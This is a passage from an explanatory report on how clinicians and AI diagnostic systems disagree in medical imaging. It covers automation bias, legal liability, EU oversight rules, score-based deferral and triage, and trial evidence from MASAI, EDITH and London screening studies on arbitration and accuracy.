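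Following the AI system every time would be a poor policy even here, since its main answer missed 9 of the 35 precancerous or malignant lesions in the test set. When clinicians used the AI system, their sensitivity for such lesions rose from 53.9% to 75.0%, while their specificity fell only from 90.6% to 88.1%. Hou and colleagues point out that some of the improvement may have come from looking at the cases a second time. A second look is less likely to explain the errors, because clinicians abandoned a right answer 5.1% of the time when the AI system agreed with it, but switched from a right answer to the AI system's wrong one 23.5% of the time.

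Other studies have found more under-reliance. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which 227 radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions about chest X-rays. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed 12 British radiographers bone X-rays, followed by a heatmap and a diagnosis from an AI system. Only two said they would change their minds in response to both. But the researchers used the radiographers' majority opinion as the right answer, so the study can't show that the radiographers should have changed their minds more often.

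Distrust is also sensible if a system is often wrong. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who had access to a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Thirty-three trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only 2 trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 12 thought its false alarms were acceptably rare, and several complained that it flagged harmless calcium deposits or flaws in the image as blood. A radiologist who has dismissed dozens of such alerts has good reason to doubt the next one, but may then dismiss an alert that is correct.

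Only 4 of the 65 said that they looked less carefully at a scan after the tool had marked it negative. Taib and colleagues studied a different task, but their results make these self-reports hard to trust. People probably wouldn't notice a change of 0.03 fixations per second in their own behaviour.

The two problems may often coexist because an alert and the absence of one affect people differently. An alert gives the clinician something specific to inspect and reject, and people who see many false alarms get used to rejecting them. When the AI system finds nothing, the clinician has nothing specific to check. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, readers changed a positive assessment to a negative one 168 times after seeing the AI output, but a negative assessment to a positive one only 6 times. In screening, this pattern would reduce unnecessary recalls, but it could also lead readers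 to dismiss cancers that they had noticed and the AI system had missed.

### Disagreements over lung clots

Reader studies use selected cases, and the readers know that their decisions won't affect anyone. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues instead studied real decisions, using data on 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced AI for pulmonary embolism at eight sites between 2019 and 2022.

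The radiologists agreed with the AI system on 97% of the scans it classified as negative and 84% of those it classified as positive. This fits the pattern of accepting negative outputs more readily than positive ones, but a difference would be likely even if every radiologist used the system perfectly. Most people scanned for a clot don't have one, so a negative output is more likely to be right than a positive one.

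Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI system's positive findings in the first year and only 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned from experience that the alerts were usually right, or they may have become used to accepting them. The researchers say the data are consistent with both explanations.

Whether a 12% rejection rate is too low depends on how often the alerts were wrong. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an analysis that puts the average sensitivity of such systems at 88% and their specificity at 86%. If 15% of scans showed a clot, only about 53% of the positive findings from a system with those figures would be correct, and radiologists ought to reject nearly half of them. The system in these hospitals may well have been more specific than average, in which case 12% could be about right.

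Patient outcomes don't settle the question either. Death rates at 30 days, 90 days and one year were roughly the same before and after the AI system was introduced. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and they were probably not typical. Where the radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot and the AI system had not, both found no clot on 54% of the new scans. The radiologist might have been wrong the first time, or treatment might have dissolved the clot.

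The results better support the claim that the adviser design is quick. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours even though the number of scans grew by 16%. The AI system didn't make diagnosis faster on average, but settling disagreements without a third person didn't cause a growing backlog.

Another problem is that the outcome depends on who reads the scan. Some radiologists rejected half of the system's positive findings and others almost none, and large differences persisted after five years of use. Radiologists who looked at few or many of the alerts disagreed with the system more than those who looked at a moderate share, perhaps because those who looked at few ignored the system and those who looked at many checked it closely. A hospital could reduce this variation by sending disputed scans to a small group of arbitrators, but it would have to reach them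 in time to treat a patient with a clot.

A falling rejection rate is especially concerning if the AI system gets worse. Hall quotes Paola Clauser's editorial on Taib and colleagues' study. Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, warns that people used to a good system may not notice when a software update changes its performance. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of local cases. This testing seems essential in the adviser design, because there is no arbiter to notice a run of strange disagreements.

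### Who is liable for a mistake

A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis may sue, whether the clinician followed a wrong AI system or overrode a correct one. In an analysis reported by Health Imaging, Mezrich, a radiologist at Yale, says the law treats AI used for decision support as the radiologist's tool rather than as a colleague. A radiologist who follows it therefore can't simply blame the machine. He also mentions vicarious liability, under which a hospital is responsible for its staff, and product liability, under which a manufacturer is responsible for a defective product.

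Real verdicts are scarce because most malpractice cases end in private settlements and those that reach court can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomised experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied whether an AI system was involved, what it found and whether jurors heard about its error rate. The results for the brain bleed follow.

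| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed; no mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The radiologist and the AI system both missed it | 50% |
| Both missed it, and jurors learned how often the AI system's negative results are wrong | About a third |
| The AI system found it and the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version, but jurors were much harsher when the AI system had found it, perhaps because its output made the bleed seem easy to find. They did not hear about the false alarms that the same radiologist might have correctly dismissed. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and Brown University reports that jurors were more lenient when they learned about the AI's error rates.

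When both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed, the jurors were no harsher than when the radiologist had worked without AI. This is the experiment's closest match to a radiologist following bad advice. An earlier survey of 2,000 American adults suggests something similar, though it asked about treatment decisions rather than scans. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports the researchers' conclusion that doctors who follow AI advice are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

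A clinician who worries about being sued is therefore safest agreeing with the AI system, which isn't always best for the patient. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then face anxiety and extra tests. In Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey, 21 of the 65 radiologists felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the tool. Holding a lone decision-maker accountable might make them more compliant rather than more careful, as was intended.

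Sequential reading could reduce this pressure. In a second experiment, which Penn State describes, the same group gave 282 people one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In both, the AI system correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist decided there was no bleed. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the alert. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after the alert. Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026) that reading everything twice takes more time, and said each practice has to weigh this for itself.

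Neither experiment included an arbiter, so any effect of arbitration on liability is a guess. Jurors seem to give credit for extra checking, and review by another qualified person is a stronger check than a second look by the same one. Arbitration would also give a nervous radiologist an alternative to agreeing with an alert they think is false. But an arbiter who dismissed a correct alert could face the same criticism as the first reader, perhaps more, since two people would then have dismissed it. A hospital that is liable for both of them would be better off only if arbitration led to fewer mistakes or convinced jurors that the hospital had been careful.

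### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight but doesn't require arbitration. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

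This duty doesn't yet apply to AI in medical devices. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, including medical devices.

A reading clinician who has the training and authority to override the AI system could provide this kind of oversight alone. It is less certain that being aware of automation bias would protect them from it. Hou and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong AI recommendations harmed the performance of doctors trained in AI literacy. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for diagnosis,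 so a hospital can meet the oversight duty without a second clinician.

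## The case for routing by score instead of by disagreement

When an AI system serves as second reader or adviser, a person still reads every examination. A programme can instead run the AI system first and use its score to decide how many people read each examination. Some examinations then get one human reader instead of two, or none, so many disagreements never arise. Under deferral, the AI system decides some cases alone and passes the rest to people. Under triage, people decide every case, but the score determines how many of them read it.

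### A rule with two thresholds

Deferral needs a rule for choosing which cases to pass to a human reader. Suppose a woman's score corresponds to a probability p that she has cancer. Let M be the loss from missing a cancer, F the loss from recalling a healthy woman and R the loss from using a human read. The human reader has sensitivity s and specificity c, and a correct decision adds no loss apart from R when a human reads the case.

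| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The AI system clears her | pM |
| The AI system recalls her | (1 − p)F |
| A person reads her mammogram | R + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − c)F |

The last line is the longest because people also miss cancers and recall healthy women. Comparing it with the first line shows that the AI system should clear her if

p < [R + (1 − c)F] / [sM + (1 − c)F]

Comparing it with the second line shows that the AI system should recall her if

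p > [cF − R] / [(1 − s)M + cF]

Between these two thresholds, a person should read.

For an example with invented costs, let a human read cost 1, a false recall 50 and a missed cancer 1,000. If the reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%, the lower threshold is 3/802, or about 0.37%, and the upper one is 47/248, or about 19%. Three women with different scores would then have these expected costs:

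| Probability of cancer | AI system clears | Person reads | AI system recalls | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 3.2 | 50.0 | Clear |
| 2% | 20.0 | 7.0 | 49.0 | Read |
| 30% | 300.0 | 62.4 | 35.0 | Recall |

The result depends heavily on the weight given to a missed cancer, which is partly a value judgement. Doubling that weight to 2,000 lowers the thresholds to about 0.19% and 10%. The cost of a human read matters less. Even if human reads were free, the AI system should still clear women whose probability of cancer is below 0.25%, because a human reader would wrongly recall 4% of the healthy women in this group and find very few cancers.

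A more accurate human process mainly raises the upper threshold. If two readers and an arbiter use 2.1 reads per woman and together reach a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the lower threshold barely changes, to 0.34%, but the upper one rises from 19% to 31%. Good arbitration therefore weakens the case for letting an AI system recall women by itself much more than it weakens the case for letting the system clear them.

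The rule also assumes that the reader is equally good at finding cancers at every score. If cancers with low scores are faint, people will miss many of them too. If the reader found only 40% of them, the lower threshold would rise to 0.75%, because reading those mammograms would find fewer cancers. The threshold would fall if the reader were good at spotting the cancers that the AI system scores low.

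Routing by score also requires an accurate p. An AI score is often only a ranking, so a programme has to work out from its own records what proportion of women at each score have cancer. If the scores drift after a software update, disagreements with human readers would give an early warning, but only for mammograms that people still read. Unless people also read a random sample of the mammograms the AI system clears, the programme would learn of the missed cancers only when they appeared months or years later.

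### From decision referral to routing by uncertainty

In 2022, Leibig and colleagues proposed a version of deferral for breast screening called "decision referral". Their AI system decided the examinations about which it was most confident and referred the others to a radiologist. A year later, researchers at Google and elsewhere published CoDoC, which also takes the clinicians' record into account. It uses past cases to learn the scores at which clinicians were more reliable than the AI system, and defers to clinicians at those scores. The rule above assumes that s and c are the same at every score, whereas CoDoC replaces that assumption with an estimate from data.

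A Dutch study from 2025 used the AI system's uncertainty as well as its score. Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested the idea on 41,469 mammograms from the Dutch screening programme, as Allegretto describes in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. If the AI system was certain enough, it decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The researchers chose the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half.

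The measure of uncertainty that worked best was the entropy of the average probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region. For a single probability p, entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 50% and falls to about 0.08 when p is 1% or 99%. It is therefore the same for a confident "cancer" and an equally confident "no cancer". The cost rule's thresholds in the example, 0.37% and 19%, were not symmetric around 50% because missing a cancer is much worse than a false recall. A programme that used entropy would still have to check that the AI system's confident clearances were safe enough.

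Radiologists read 61.9% of the mammograms under this scheme. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, against 23.9 with ordinary double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000 either way. (Allegretto gives these rates as percentages, but the dataset contained only 332 screen-detected cancers, so they must be per 1,000.) The AI system was also better at telling cancer from normal tissue when it was certain. Its area under the curve, the chance that it scores a random mammogram with cancer above a random one without, was 0.96 for certain cases and 0.87 for uncertain ones.

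Verboom told AuntMinnieEurope that radiologists also made more mistakes on the mammograms the AI system was uncertain about. Deferral therefore sends radiologists the cases they find harder, so their usual accuracy overstates how well they will do on them.

Routing by score can miss a cancer that disagreement between radiologists would catch. In one case in the study, the first radiologist judged a woman's breast normal, the second found it suspicious, and an arbiter recalled her. She had ductal carcinoma in situ. The AI system gave her a low score with enough certainty that it would have cleared her without any radiologist seeing her mammogram. Allegretto presents hers as the only screen-detected cancer that the AI system would have missed in this way. However, the dataset included just 34 interval cancers, so the study provides little evidence on whether the scheme would change how many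 cancers appear between screens.

### Predicting disagreements and automating the arbiter

An AI system's uncertainty indirectly indicates whether a clinician will disagree with it. Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, propose training a separate model to predict disagreement directly. They used records from Nam Dinh Hospital in Vietnam, where radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI tool called DrAid. For each of about 20 findings, such as a fracture or a collapsed lung, they compared the tool's output with the radiologist's final report on 9,775 patients.

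The reported disagreement rate averages 6.5% per finding, although the rates listed for individual findings average 5.3%. The radiologist and the tool rarely disagreed on most findings. The main exception was "no finding", on which they differed in 26.6% of cases.

In the proposed system, a radiologist must answer yes or no to any urgent finding on which the model predicts a disagreement. Less urgent findings with a predicted disagreement appear in a list that the radiologist can scan quickly. If the model predicts agreement, the software automatically adds the finding to the report or leaves it out, and the radiologist can change this. The system uses arbitration only when the radiologist rejects a prediction about an urgent finding and another model rates that prediction as trustworthy. A second reader then gets a neutral question, such as whether the patient has a fracture, without learning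 what either side concluded.

Sanchez and colleagues calculated that this would reduce radiologists' work by 4.8% even if 5% of disagreements on urgent findings received a second read. But the saving comes from a simulation that assumed how long each task takes and how accurate the disagreement model is. By default, the model was assumed to detect 80% of disagreements and wrongly predict disagreement in 3% of agreements. With a disagreement rate of 6.5%, 1,000 findings would produce 52 correct warnings and 28 false ones. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that the design needs fewer false warnings.

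One radiologist labelled more than 99% of the samples, which is a bigger limitation. A model trained on these data would learn when that person tends to disagree, which may not apply to a colleague. The study also took the final report as correct, so its data don't show which disagreements were the radiologist's mistakes. Routing by predicted disagreement would be risky if a radiologist habitually agreed with the AI system's errors, because the model would predict agreement and nobody would check the case again.

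A more radical proposal keeps arbitration but gives the job to a language model. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a model acting as attending physician reads a patient's notes and judges a list of possible diagnoses. It then sets up three copies of the same model, with different instructions, to act as specialists. Each specialist votes to keep or refuse each diagnosis, or abstains, and quotes evidence from the notes. If the specialists who vote all agree and outnumber those who abstain, their verdict stands. If most abstain, the attending physician's first judgement stands. The attending physician arbitrates only when some specialists vote to keep a diagnosis and others vote to refuse it, and it does so by weighing their arguments instead of counting votes.

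The test used 2,000 hospital discharge notes, each with a list of correct and incorrect diagnoses to choose from. With Llama 3.1 70B, the system scored 87.5 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both accepting wrong diagnoses and rejecting correct ones. A single model scored 78.7, and a simple majority vote of several copies scored 85.8. Majority voting, which needs no arbiter, therefore achieved most of the gain with this model. With a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, the system had a larger lead over the next-best method, scoring 82.2 against 76.5.

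No person took part in this test, so it didn't involve a disagreement between a clinician and an AI system. The models saw no images, and discharge notes describe patients whom doctors have already investigated. The specialists and the arbiter were the same model, so they probably share many errors, which limits what arbitration can add. A language model does give reasons, unlike the image-reading systems that worried Kempt and Nagel. But their rule still requires another physician, partly because someone has to be responsible for the decision.

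### Five pathways in an Australian simulation

Deferral and triage save work in different ways. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues compared them on the same 149,105 screening episodes from the Australian state of Victoria in a 2024 preprint, *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction for population mammographic screening*. The programme there uses double reading, and the arbiter sees both readers' opinions.

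The team simulated five alternatives. Letting the AI system decide every case alone did not match two readers and an arbiter, and neither did having it advise a single reader. In the other three, the AI system replaced the second reader, decided only the cases with very high or very low scores ("band-pass"), or sent most women to a single reader and the rest to the usual process (triage). The results below assume that the AI system's output did not influence any reader.

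| | Current process | AI as second reader | Band-pass | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.8% | 82.3% | 81.7% | 77.2% |
| Specificity | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| Human reads | 308,091 | 160,132 | 59,453 | 166,292 |
| Third reads (arbitration) | 9,881 | 11,027 | 3,173 | 2,276 |

Replacing the second reader found the most cancers but increased arbitration by 11.6%. Band-pass found almost as many, recalled fewer healthy women and reduced arbitration by 67.9%. Judging by the number of reads, the AI system decided about four in five cases without a person. Band-pass provides the simulation's strongest evidence for routing by score, but it is also the design that a health service would find hardest to accept. Frazer and colleagues expect concerns about bias, quality assurance and legal responsibility.

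Triage did worse than the current process because most women lost their second reader without any offsetting benefit. It would match the current process if readers changed their decisions in 15% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI system, and only when the AI system was right.

The team then tested the effect of automation bias by assuming that readers who disagreed with the AI system switched to its answer a certain share of the time, whether or not it was right. According to the preprint's abstract, this harms pathways with several readers and helps a single reader. This is because any pathway whose readers always follow the AI system performs the same as the AI system alone, which had a sensitivity of 75.0% and a specificity of 96.0%. That was better than the average single reader but worse than several readers working together.

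When the AI system replaced the second reader, only the arbiter saw its output. Arbiters had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 56.3%, presumably because disputed cases are difficult and arbiters tended to recall patients when in doubt. An arbiter who copied a less sensitive AI system would miss cancers that arbitration normally catches. Even so, the arbiter would have to reverse about 30% of disagreements before the pathway's sensitivity fell below that of the current process.

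The abstract is too general about triage, which was less susceptible to automation bias. When readers followed the AI system whether it was right or wrong, triage results barely changed, though they stayed slightly below those of the current process. Triage results were much worse only when readers adopted the AI system's mistakes but not its correct answers, which reduced sensitivity to about 73%.

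All these figures come from old records. When the AI system flagged a woman whose case had not gone to a third reader, the team had to simulate the arbiter's decision from third readers' past performance. The team also didn't model how readers might behave if the mix of cases changed. A trial is needed to measure these reactions, since a radiologist whose list contained only low scores might become less alert, and one whose list contained only high scores might recall women more readily.

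### What MASAI found

The largest completed test of triage is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which ran in Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. A computer randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, a system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10.

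Transpara also advised the radiologists, who saw its score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could turn on marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without them. The software flagged the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall the women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The analysis covered 105,915 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the reads, recalls and detected cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

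| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human reads | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group needed 44.2% fewer reads, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women. The two groups had almost the same number of false recalls, at 772 and 765.

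The trial's main purpose was to check that the saving in work did not lead to more interval cancers. The rate in the AI-supported group was 0.88 times that in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval was just below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set in advance. The result makes an increase of a fifth unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller increase or establish a decrease. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.28 more to 0.70 fewer.

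Sensitivity here counts only interval cancers as missed. The rates imply 82 of these in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other. Sensitivity rose mostly because radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI support, and only partly because 11 fewer appeared later. Participants were assigned at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, the remaining 65 or so of the 76 must be cancers that ordinary screening would have found at a later round, or that would never have caused harm.

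The evidence suggests that many of the extra cancers mattered. Hernström and colleagues found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI-supported group and no increase in the least aggressive grade of ductal carcinoma in situ. An expert panel interprets this as a sign of real clinical benefit in its position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, as expected with early detection. But overdiagnosed cancers could also look like this, and the next round of screening will be more informative.

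### What happened when radiologists and Transpara disagreed

Radiologists, not Transpara, decided which women to recall in MASAI. A radiologist who saw something suspicious on a mammogram with a low score could still recall the woman. If the score was high but the radiologists saw nothing suspicious, they could clear her, although for the top 1% of scores they had to consider the finding an obvious false alarm. A disagreement with the AI system did not automatically involve anyone else.

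In both groups, radiologists could choose to send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. The second reader in double reading also saw the first reader's opinion in both groups. Cooper and colleagues found that second readers disagree less often when they can see the first opinion, so some potential disagreements may never have surfaced.

MASAI can't show what arbitration contributed because its two groups differed in the number of readers, whether the radiologists saw AI scores and marks, and whether they were told to recall the women at highest risk. Women weren't randomly assigned to have a disagreement settled by a consensus meeting or by the radiologist alone. The radiologists also knew which group they were reading, which may have made them more careful with one group than the other.

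Removing a second reader can't by itself find more cancers, and in the Australian simulation, triage without any influence on the readers lost 35 of them. The extra cancers in MASAI therefore probably came from the help that the radiologists received, including the prompt to look hard at the highest scores. If so, triage accounts for most of the saving in work, and advice accounts for most of the gain in detection. A service that copied only the triage might save the same amount of work but find fewer cancers.

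Lång and colleagues also note that the single readings behind these results came only from radiologists with more than two years' experience. All the reading took place at one site in Malmö, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

### EDITH and its arbitration rule

The British trial EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will compare triage, AI as a second reader, and ordinary double reading. It began recruiting at Cambridge University Hospitals in November 2026 and will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), gives a target of 660,000.

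In the EDITH trial, the AI system first sorts mammograms by likelihood of cancer (University of Warwick, *EDITH Participant Information Sheet*, 2026). Press reports have confused this design, with dpa-AFX writing that NHS experts would do the sorting. The trial assigns whole clinic days at random to one of three groups.

| Group | Who reads |
|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | Two people |
| AI as second reader | One person, then the AI system |
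| AI triage | The AI system first, then one person if the likelihood of cancer is low and two if it is high |

In the triage group, the readers know the AI system's result. According to the registry entry, a third expert or a panel arbitrates disagreements over recall, and images with a very high AI score always go to arbitration, even if the readers agree. The rule about very high scores appears after the description of triage, and it is unclear from the entry whether it also applies when the AI system is the second reader.

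An important difference from MASAI is that in EDITH an arbiter has to review very high scores. In MASAI, radiologists had instructions to recall women with such scores unless the alarm was obviously false, and a radiologist could dismiss the finding without asking anyone. The cost rule above supports requiring an arbiter, since a more accurate human process is most useful when the probability of cancer is high. This will create extra work, but perhaps not much. If "very high" meant the top 1%, as in MASAI, a third of 660,000 women would produce about 2,200 such cases over the whole trial.

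It is less clear what happens when a single reader wants to recall a woman whom the AI system rated low risk. According to the registry entry, at least two people will make final decisions about cancer detection, so the case presumably goes to an arbiter. This can't apply to every woman, because if one reader and the AI system both clear her, only one person has seen her images.

EDITH will count an AI pathway as better if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than ordinary screening, a difference based on MASAI. It will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. Like MASAI's early reports, the first analysis will not include interval cancers, because they won't be known yet. If the AI system can't read a woman's mammogram, for example because she has breast implants, two people will read it. The analysis will still keep her in her original group, so the results should fairly reflect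 how each pathway would work in practice.

Each centre will use one AI system, allocated at random. The researchers will also record the arbitration rate in each group and how readers behave with different AI systems and thresholds. This should show how many disagreements triage prevents compared with using AI as a second reader, which MASAI couldn't show. But all three groups keep a human arbiter, so EDITH won't directly test whether patients would do as well without one.

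## Accuracy before and after arbitration

EDITH's results are years away, and until then the best evidence on how arbiters affect accuracy comes from Warren and colleagues. In their study, 22 readers settled disagreements between a first reader and an AI system that replaced the second reader. Together, the first reader and the AI system flagged many more cancers than two human readers did. The arbiters rejected most of the extra flags, and after arbitration the two pathways were almost equally accurate.

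### Why simulations were not enough

Old records usually contain no arbiter's decision for women whom both original readers cleared, so several teams have simulated those decisions. Warren and colleagues cite, for example, *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation of breast cancer screening mammograms*, by Marinovich and colleagues (2024).

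A simulation leaves out how real arbiters react to the AI system, and its result depends on the rule used to supply missing arbitration decisions. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* used the original arbiter's decision if there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's. If both human readers had cleared a woman and the AI system flagged her, the simulated arbiter always cleared her. In the simulation, double reading with AI could therefore never detect a cancer that both human readers had missed, but it could miss one that only the second reader had noticed. Unsurprisingly, sensitivity in the British data was slightly lower with AI, at 83.9% compared with 86.1% without it.

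*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same Google system as Warren and colleagues, using the records of 115,973 women at five English services, and counted cancers before any arbitration. The first reader and the AI system flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that two human readers had flagged. Detection would increase by 18% to 20% only if arbiters upheld every correct flag.

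According to *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, simulations of this kind have found lower, similar or higher sensitivity with AI, depending on the threshold and the population. Different assumptions about the arbiter probably also contributed to the variation.

### How the study worked

Warren and colleagues sampled 25,000 women from each of two London screening centres, mostly from 2016, and analysed 45,602 of the 50,000. Every woman was in both arms. The human arm used the recorded decisions of her first and second readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI system's, using a threshold chosen separately for each centre. Centre 1 arbitrates only disagreements, while centre 2 arbitrates every recall, even if both readers agree. Across the two arms, 8,732 cases needed arbitration.

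The arbiters were 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers with an average of 13.5 years' experience. They read 6,000 examinations a year on average, but at least one read only 2,300, less than half the number expected of an arbiter under English guidance. Only one had used AI before. The developer trained them with a ten-minute video and 100 example cases that showed the AI system's decision and the right answer.

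The arbitrators worked in pairs, on batches of ten cases that mixed the two arms. Each pair first looked at the woman's mammograms, including any from her previous screen. The pair then saw either the two readers' opinions or, in the AI arm, the first reader's opinion and the AI system's marks. The system drew a box around each suspicious area but didn't show a score, so a borderline finding was marked the same way as a near-certain one.

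The pairs arbitrated the human arm afresh, even though the real outcomes were on record. The original services had recalled all 352 women whose cancer they found at that screen, but the pairs cleared 26 of them. These may have been borderline cases on which any two panels might differ, or people may decide differently when no patient is waiting for the result. Either way, comparing the AI arm with the original outcomes would have blamed the AI system for missed cancers that also occurred without it.

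### What arbitration changed

A recall by either reader counts as a flag in the "before" columns. The numbers of women are calculated from the published percentages.

| | AI arm, before | AI arm, after | Human arm, before | Human arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 65.4% | 49.2% | 55.7% | 48.0% |
| Specificity | 88.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| Women with cancer flagged (of 723) | 473 | 356 | 403 | 347 |
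| Women without cancer flagged (of 44,879) | about 5,300 | about 1,440 | about 3,900 | about 1,570 |

Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 70 more cancers than the human arm and about 1,400 more healthy women. After arbitration, it had detected only 9 more cancers but had slightly fewer false recalls. Its final sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2) and its specificity 0.3 points higher (0.0 to 0.6).

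The gain in specificity came from centre 1, where the recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%. The rate barely changed at centre 2. One possible reason for the difference is that centre 1 does not arbitrate recalls when both readers agree. Kelly and colleagues report that second readers at both centres could see the first reader's opinion, so they may have agreed to some unnecessary recalls that the AI system would have sent to an arbiter. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* similarly concludes that AI's effect on recalls seems to depend on the threshold and on how programmes arbitrate disagreements, not on the algorithm.

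### Why sensitivity is close to 50%

The finding that screening missed about half of all cancers depends on an unusually strict definition. Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the screen, which gave 352 found at the screen itself, 136 interval cancers and 235 next-round cancers. A process that repeated the original services' decisions exactly would find 352 of the 723, or 48.7%.

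Without the next-round cancers, sensitivity after arbitration would be about 69% in the AI arm and 68% in the human arm. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI system's sensitivity on its own was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at the screen and 54.1% when they counted cancers over 39 months. None of these figures is comparable with the 80.5% in MASAI, where interval cancers were counted over two years.

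Long follow-up can show whether the AI system finds cancers earlier than people do. But no reader could detect every cancer diagnosed during follow-up, because some are not visible on the original mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers and found no visible abnormality in 82 of them.

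### What the 5-point margin shows

The study's main test was whether the AI arm was non-inferior to the human arm, with a margin of 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity.

The five-point margin is generous. A five-point drop in sensitivity would mean missing about 36 more of the 723 cancers, a tenth of the number the human arm found. A five-point drop in specificity would add more than 2,200 false recalls to the human arm's roughly 1,570. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used a smaller margin for specificity.

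The confidence intervals are much more reassuring than the margin. Their lower ends are −0.7 points for sensitivity, or about 5 fewer cancers detected, and roughly zero for specificity. A large overall loss of accuracy is therefore unlikely under the study's conditions.

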